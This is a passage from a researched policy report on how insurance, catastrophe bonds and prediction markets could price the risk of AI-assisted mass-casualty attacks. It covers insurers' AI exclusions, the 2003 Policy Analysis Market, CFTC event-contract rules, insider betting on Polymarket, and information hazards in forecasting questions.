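With certification, investors in a bond on AI misuse would have the advantage of knowing in advance whose decision counted. But governments have no procedure for certifying that an AI system helped an attacker, and a government would have to create one before anybody could sell the bond. The rules would also differ between countries. IFTRIP, an international forum for national terrorism insurance schemes, compares them in *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), which sets out how each scheme is triggered and where its exclusions may leave gaps.

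### What insurers had done by late 2026

Nobody appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by early December 2026. Some large insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reported in February that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims arising from AI systems such as chatbots. Testudo, a start-up, planned to insure such claims. Dumaual (2026) reported in May that separate AI liability policies were also emerging in Asia.

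These policies and exclusions mostly concern lawsuits against businesses that use AI, so they provide little information about the risk of mass-casualty attacks. Insurers can cover even likely losses if they can estimate them and the claims don't all arrive at once, so an exclusion doesn't show that an insurer thinks a disaster is likely. With AI, insurers have few past claims to go on, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

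AIG does sell cover for a technological failure that it can measure. *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* (Willard, 2026) describes a policy that pays when cloud computing services go down. The length of an outage is measurable, and the insurer doesn't have to prove whose fault it was. The contrast with AIG's request about chatbots suggests that the problem of attributing fault is at least part of what puts insurers off AI.

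Insurers can also end up covering AI-enabled attacks under policies that don't mention AI. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* tells customers that AI is a new category of risk and also changes the risks that existing cyber, crime and liability policies cover. If a hacker uses AI to break into a company, an ordinary cyber policy may pay as it would for any other break-in. Nobody then has to measure uplift, but the claim doesn't record AI's part in the loss.

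Catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks work in a similar way, and a price on AI misuse is most likely to appear there first. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos raised fears of more powerful hacking, the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds could withstand the turbulence. Willard (2026) reported this in July in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*. By September there had been no new cyber bonds of the main publicly marketed type in 2026. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance market and treated AI as a factor for the future. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics were more concerned about the longer term, and their joint analysis identified AI as a new pathway for risks that spread through the whole economy. Willard (2026) summarised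 the analysis that month in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*.

### Reading AI's share from a pair of prices

We could learn more from comparing two prices than from interpreting one. Suppose investors can buy a bond that loses its value after any attack that kills 1,000 people, and another that does so only if AI gave the attackers material help. The first pays 4.4% a year above the safe rate and the second pays 1.1% above it. If investors charge the same multiple of the expected loss on both, they expect AI to give provable help in a quarter of such attacks, whether that multiple is two or seven. The companion question without an AI clause allows the same comparison.

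The multiples might differ, because investors charge more for unfamiliar terms. If they wanted 2.2 times the expected loss on the ordinary bond but 5 times on the AI bond, the same two prices would imply expected losses of 2% and 0.22%, and AI's share would be 11%. Using identical wording for everything except the AI clause would minimize this difference but not remove it.

Another approach is to compare prices of the same bond at different dates, and Pool Re's bonds already allow a rough version of this. Between 2025 and 2026, the expected loss barely changed, from 2.54% to 2.52%, while the payment to investors fell from 5.9% to 5.5%. If investors had privately added half a percentage point to the expected loss because of AI, and charged the same multiple of expected loss as in 2025, they would have demanded about 7%.

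This is weak evidence that investors saw no growing danger from AI-enabled terrorism. The amount of money in catastrophe bonds and similar securities grew by 18% in 2025, and greater demand for the same bonds lowers what they pay. The bonds also cover British property, not lives, so someone who expected AI to help terrorists start an epidemic could have bought the 2026 bond without contradicting themselves.

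## Law, perverse incentives and dangerous information

Investors can buy a bond that loses its value after a terrorist attack, but hardly anyone can buy a contract that pays a dollar after one. The best-known public questions about biological attacks involve no real money, partly because tying up money for years is costly. American law also makes it very hard for exchanges to list such contracts, and many people fear that a market on attacks would reward attackers. The Pentagon cancelled a project over that fear in 2003, before anyone had traded on it.

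### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding experiments with prediction markets. One of them, the Policy Analysis Market, came from a firm called Net Exchange and a team that included Robin Hanson. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in each of eight countries every quarter. They would also have forecast some worldwide totals, including American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. The designers most wanted forecasts of combinations, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

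The eight countries were all in or near the Middle East, from Egypt to Iran. The team had hoped to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge how much instability had occurred, charged too much. The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited each bet to only a few tens of dollars. It planned to start in September 2003 with a hundred testers, each with $100 of the project's money, and to admit the public the following January. Reason (2003) described a much larger market, with 10,000 traders by October at a cost of $8 million. According to Hanson, DARPA's programme manager had asked for another $8 million but never received it.

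On 28 July 2003 two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists the headlines that followed, including "Betting on Terror" on ABC and a CBS item about traders profiting from attacks or assassinations. The secretary of defence cancelled the programme the next morning. Hanson says that the accusation was false, that nobody in Congress had asked the team whether it was true, and that DARPA did not defend itself.

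Hanson is right that the main contracts were about countries and totals, but the senators' mistake was easy to make. A faint sample screen in the background of the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible topics. DARPA's report to Congress in May had described the research in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel. A contract on total Western casualties could also have rewarded someone who carried out a large attack, although the possible winnings, a few tens of dollars, were too small to motivate mass murder.

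Econlib (2005) reported that Hanson later studied press coverage of the market and found that better-informed articles were more favourable to it. He had helped to design the market, so his reading was not neutral.

### What US law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American exchanges that list event contracts. In 2010 Congress added a "special rule" on these contracts to the Commodity Exchange Act. Under the rule, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule. Exchanges may not list a contract once the CFTC has made that finding.

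The Act lets the CFTC choose whether to ban contracts involving the named activities, but the CFTC's Rule 40.11, adopted in 2011, forbids exchanges to list any contract that involves, relates to or references them. In practice the CFTC still examined disputed contracts one at a time. In 2024 a federal court in Washington overturned the CFTC's decision to block Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC had argued that trading them amounted to gambling, but the court held that a contract involves a named activity only if the event it pays on relates to that activity.

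The CFTC under its previous leadership had proposed to write the outright ban more firmly into the rule. The CFTC (2026) withdrew that proposal in February, proposed a softer version in June and approved it on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains that the new rule bans no category automatically. The CFTC has 10 days after an exchange lists a contract to begin a review and 90 days to finish it. If it issues no order by then, the contract can stay. However, the CFTC expects to reject the "overwhelming majority" of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The change takes effect 60 days after official publication, so the 2011 ban still applies until at least February 2027.

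The redrafted question about 1,000 deaths leaves out the word "terrorists", but a contract on it would still concern unlawful activity, because killing a thousand people is a crime whatever the motive. In June the CFTC wrote that it would "likely" reject contracts on unlawful activity, apart from those on general crime rates. In its view, unclear settlement rules and the risks of manipulation and insider trading also count against a contract. A contract that depends on how much a chatbot helped a killer would do badly on all three.

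The courts have not settled who regulates event contracts in general. Several states treat sports contracts as gambling, and the CFTC has sued to stop those states. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports that the two sides may now dispute whether the December rule makes an appeals court's decision moot. A victory for Kalshi would do little for contracts on attacks, because Kalshi wants to be regulated by the CFTC, which expects to reject those contracts.

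These rules apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC, so they don't cover Metaculus or stop an offshore platform from taking bets on war. By mid-March 2026, Polymarket had settled 2,270 markets on military and defence topics, with $1.9 billion in trading. Members of Congress have proposed the BETS OFF Act, which would ban wagers on terrorism, war, assassination and any event whose outcome one person could know or control.

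The rules don't cover terrorism bonds because no such exchange lists them. The bonds are also less dangerous, because the party paid after an attack is an identifiable insurer and the payout covers only part of its losses. Nobody can buy the insurer's side of the deal anonymously.

### Contracts on warning signs

A contract on whether OpenAI will declare that a model has reached a capability threshold would probably fall outside the special rule. Under the December rule, a contract involves an activity only if an event in that activity determines the settlement (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). This contract would settle on a company's announcement, which is neither terrorism nor a crime.

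The CFTC's own examples support this. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* quotes two from the June proposal. Under the proposal, a contract on whether Islamic State will kill more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad involves terrorism. A contract on whether the US government will improve screening at certain airports does not, even though screening is meant to stop terrorists. Until the new rule takes effect, an exchange would have to worry about the older words "relate to" and "reference", which could cover a contract on a threshold defined by help with weapons.

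Contracts on official statements are harder to classify. Suppose a contract pays when two public bodies say that AI helped an attacker. The bodies can say so only if there has been an attack, so the CFTC would have good reason to treat it as a contract on the attack itself. A contract on whether a laboratory trial will find a doubling of novices' success avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an attack.

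Exchanges would still have to show that nobody could easily rig a contract on a declaration. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC sees a heightened risk of manipulation in bets on whether a person will say certain words. A bet on whether a company will write "High" in a safety report is very similar.

### Could an attacker make money?

Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, puts the usual objection, which is that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war may lead people to manipulate events to enrich themselves. For a contract on an AI-enabled attack, the argument needs five premises:

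1. Someone can cause a qualifying attack, or knows that one is coming.
2. That person can buy many "yes" contracts cheaply.
3. The contract resolves yes.
4. The buyer, or an accomplice, collects the money and gets away with it.
5. The expected profit is large enough to change what the person does.

Some people meet the first condition. Righetti's model implies that roughly 90,000 people could carry out a biological attack. The second condition depends on how much money other people have bet against an attack, because a winner's profit comes entirely from them. Suppose they have put up $1 million at 97 cents a contract. An attacker who could take the other side of every bet at 3 cents would pay about $31,000 and gain $1 million. A real attacker would get a worse deal, because buying on this scale in a quiet market would push up the price.

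Uncertainty about the remaining premises sharply reduces the expected profit. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack has a 20% chance of killing 1,000 people, the panel has a 60% chance of recognising AI's help, and the attacker then has a 50% chance of being free to collect. The chance of a payout is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6%, so the expected payout is about $62,000, or $31,000 after the cost of the contracts. A biologist capable of such an attack could earn that in a few months of legal work, without risking life in prison or waiting, possibly until 2031, for the money.

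Even the 50% is probably too high, because under the AI clause the contract pays only if investigators find out what the attacker did with AI. They would usually have to identify the attacker first, so a payout is most likely when the attacker is dead or in custody. An accomplice could still collect, but police would have an obvious reason to check who had bought the contracts.

Money is also a poor explanation for most of the attacks so far. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers both died in their attacks. A contract would add almost nothing to the motive of people like them, though they could sell the position early to pay for equipment, or leave the payout to their families.

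A bigger market strengthens the incentive. With $100 million on the "no" side, the same calculation gives an expected profit of $3.1 million, which might tempt a criminal group. Polymarket's contract on peace with Iran attracted $345 million in trading, so large sums are possible on topics that the public follows closely. A cap on total stakes would keep the profit small, as the Policy Analysis Market's limits did. Someone planning an epidemic could already buy options that gain value when airline shares fall. The market for those options is far deeper, but brokers check their customers' identities.

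A contract with a low casualty threshold is more dangerous because a bettor could more easily cause the event. A contract on "an AI-assisted attack that injures at least one person" could pay out after a crime that almost anyone could commit. A contract that requires 1,000 deaths is safer because such an attack is very difficult to carry out.

It may also be much easier to pressure the resolver than to cause the event. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract that did not count intercepted missiles, so his report could affect who won. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes how bettors pressed Fabian to change it. One offered another journalist a share of the winnings. A second, who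 expected to lose $900,000, threatened to spend at least that much on destroying Fabian. The panel of three in the redrafted question would face the same pressure if millions of dollars depended on two votes, so keeping stakes small protects panel members as well as potential victims.

### Bets placed before military strikes

People who know about an attack in advance can profit from it without causing it. The best evidence comes from bets on military strikes. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, April 2026) examined "longshot" bets, meaning at least $2,500 from one account within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time across all of Polymarket, but 52% of the time in military and defence markets. If they had been accurately priced, they should have won at most 35% of the time.

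One case was the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. Polymarket had contracts on whether the US would strike by particular dates. Nobody made a winning longshot bet on the days before the strike. In the contracts for that Saturday, Sunday and Monday, traders placed 19 longshot bets worth $164,292 in total, mostly within hours of the attack. The eight accounts that placed them made $1.8 million. Tension with Iran was public knowledge, but the US used decoy bombers to hide the strike's timing.

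A second study, in August, produced the figures that newspapers repeated. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes accounts, called "Orcas" by the researchers, that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. The researchers found 152 Orcas active in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million, or about $53,000 each. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, puts the total across all subjects at 566, but the study itself, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), gives 556.

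The Orcas' success is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it seems, because the researchers selected accounts that won often. Landymore reports that the 152 accounts won 97.2% of the time on average, but the list excluded any account with a rate below 75%. Someone who made one lucky bet and stopped would have a perfect record. The April study gives better evidence because it compares two kinds of market. Among longshot bettors, 11% had perfect or nearly perfect records in elections and other markets that the public decides, where inside knowledge is rare, compared with 18% in markets that depend on a government, army or other institution. If the 11% is a fair measure of luck and skill, they account for about three fifths of such records in the institutional markets.

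The 52% win rate is harder to dismiss, and some of the suspicions have led to criminal cases. In one, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to profit from prediction markets. One can reasonably conclude that some insiders trade on military action without accepting that all 152 accounts belong to insiders.

An AI-enabled attack would usually have far fewer insiders than an air strike. Many people have to plan, approve and carry out an air strike, and any of them could leak it. Righetti's model covers groups of up to five people, and many real attackers have worked alone. Insiders are therefore less likely to bet before a terrorist attack than before a military one. This weakens both the objection to such markets and the main argument for them.

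### Would the trades expose a plot?

Supporters of these markets reply that a plotter who buys contracts warns everyone who is watching. Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, says that Hanson later defended what the senators had attacked, arguing that futures could help predict specific features of terrorist attacks. Peter thought markets would be much more useful for predicting how changes in security budgets affect the harm from terrorism.

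The Polymarket evidence supports part of the reply. Professional traders and automated accounts notice the Orcas' bets and copy them. When one Orca bet on American action against Iran a few hours before the bombing began, two copycats added $200,000 and $100,000, according to Landymore. The researchers worry that foreign intelligence agencies can read these signals too. If a bet is based on knowledge of a terrorist plot, it would be good for the police to notice it.

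But police would find it hard to act on a warning this weak. If the yearly risk of an attack is 0.3%, the risk in any given week is about 0.006%. Suppose a sudden jump in the price is 50 times as likely in the week before an attack as in any other week. After a jump, the chance of an attack that week would still be only 0.29%, so police who investigated every jump would look into about 350 for each real plot.

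Contracts on a particular city and day would be more useful to the police, but they also pay insiders better. In the April study's sample of contracts on Israeli attacks in Yemen, those covering more than a week had an average price of 43 cents, while those covering a single day averaged 10 cents. A winning $1,000 bet would have made a profit of $1,325 at 43 cents and $9,000 at 10 cents. A list of cities with prices could also spread panic or suggest targets to an attacker.

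Another problem with the reply is that a "yes" contract loses its value if the police stop the attack, so anyone who expects them to watch the market has little reason to buy. Someone who has already bought has a reason to keep quiet. Governments can instead pay informants for tips that prevent attacks, so that informants gain when an attack is stopped. Police watching the market might still catch careless plotters, but careful ones would avoid it.

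It is also hard to find out who made a suspicious trade. Polymarket's international site doesn't check its customers' identities, and the researchers lost track of some money in accounts that pool many users' funds. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that American exchanges face new reporting requirements for event contracts from 29 January 2027 and must collect data on traders' identities. Police could therefore identify a plotter most easily on American exchanges, but these are the least likely to list the contract.

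### Developers who know the answer

Contracts on warning signs avoid rewarding attackers, but they give an advantage to employees of AI companies. If a market had sold contracts on OpenAI's "High" score at 30 cents, in line with the survey's median forecast, anyone who had seen a draft of the ChatGPT Agent announcement could have more than tripled their money. Employees who ran the tests would have known the result even earlier. Prosecutors have charged a Google employee with insider trading, a case that the August study cites.

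Some economists defend insider trading in shares because it moves the price closer to their true value. The same argument could apply to a threshold contract, where insider trading would give the public an earlier warning. But if outsiders expect to lose to employees, they will stop trading, and the price will no longer reflect what they know. In March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information and trading by people who can influence an outcome. It can't easily enforce either ban while it doesn't know who its users are.

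A developer can also decide the outcome of a bet, because adopting precautionary safeguards like those of 2025 is a matter of judgement. No large AI company would change its decision for a few thousand dollars, but an employee who helps write the announcement might argue for wording that wins their own bet.

The company has more reason to care about the price than about the winnings. Suppose a contract on whether it will declare a dangerous capability trades at 10 cents, and the company wants to tell legislators that the market price implies only a 3% chance. If buyers want 100,000 contracts at prices above 3 cents, the company can sell them all by putting up less than $97,000. If it then doesn't make the declaration, it gets the money back with a profit, and outsiders see a reassuring price that looks like a correct forecast.

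Exchanges could bar developers' staff from these contracts and cap everyone's stakes. A better protection is to make the outcome depend on someone other than the developer, such as an independent laboratory that registers its trial in advance and publishes the result whatever it is. The laboratory's staff would also have to stay out of the market.

### Questions that reveal too much

Some forecasts are dangerous even if nobody bets on them, because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. If a question names an agent, a method and a target, a would-be attacker can infer that experts take that combination seriously. Publishing probabilities for ten agents produces a ranking. Forecasts of how much the risk would rise without each safeguard can be just as revealing, because they show which one an attacker would most like to get round.

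The reasons forecasters write down are usually more dangerous than their numbers. A forecast of 0.3% is of little use to an attacker, but a paragraph on why the figure isn't lower might describe an unpublished weakness. Good forecasters are likely to find such weaknesses because they search for ways their first answer could be wrong.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore kept their most sensitive questions out of the main event. Williams says they feared that discussion and written rationales would create information hazards. In separate surveys before and after the tournament, participants estimated the probability that pathogens would kill at least 10% of humanity, or cause its extinction, without giving reasons. Teams debated less extreme questions as usual, such as whether a bioweapon would kill 1,000 people, and wrote up their strongest arguments.

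Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces accuracy. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters were far apart on extinction from disease, where they couldn't exchange reasons, but not on the bioweapon questions they could debate. Being unable to exchange reasons may have contributed to the gap, but it shouldn't be taken as the whole explanation, because the extinction question was also more extreme, and the two groups stayed far apart on extinction from AI, which they did debate.

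Righetti withheld most of the reasoning behind the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. A reader who thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 60% is left with a baseline risk of 0.04% to 0.46% a year and no argument to help narrow that twelvefold range. Private reasons also make forecasts less persuasive. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that probabilities alone "win few hearts and minds", because people want to know what the numbers mean.

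Karger and colleagues propose screening questions for information hazards before anyone answers them. They also describe a way to score forecasts that may take decades to resolve. Organisers split accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each predicts the other's median answer. They get their scores within days and don't have to publish their reasons. But the scores measure agreement, so two teams that share a mistaken belief about pathogens would both do well.

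For questions about AI misuse, the simplest precaution is to describe the harm and leave out the means. The redrafted question specifies 1,000 deaths and material help from AI without naming a weapon, and forecasters lose very little from the omission. Where the reasons matter, a small group of vetted people can share them privately and publish only their probabilities and the general points in dispute. This lets members correct each other's mistakes, though outsiders still have to trust them. Organisers could measure how much withholding reasons worsens forecasts by letting half the teams exchange reasons on harmless questions while the other half share only numbers.
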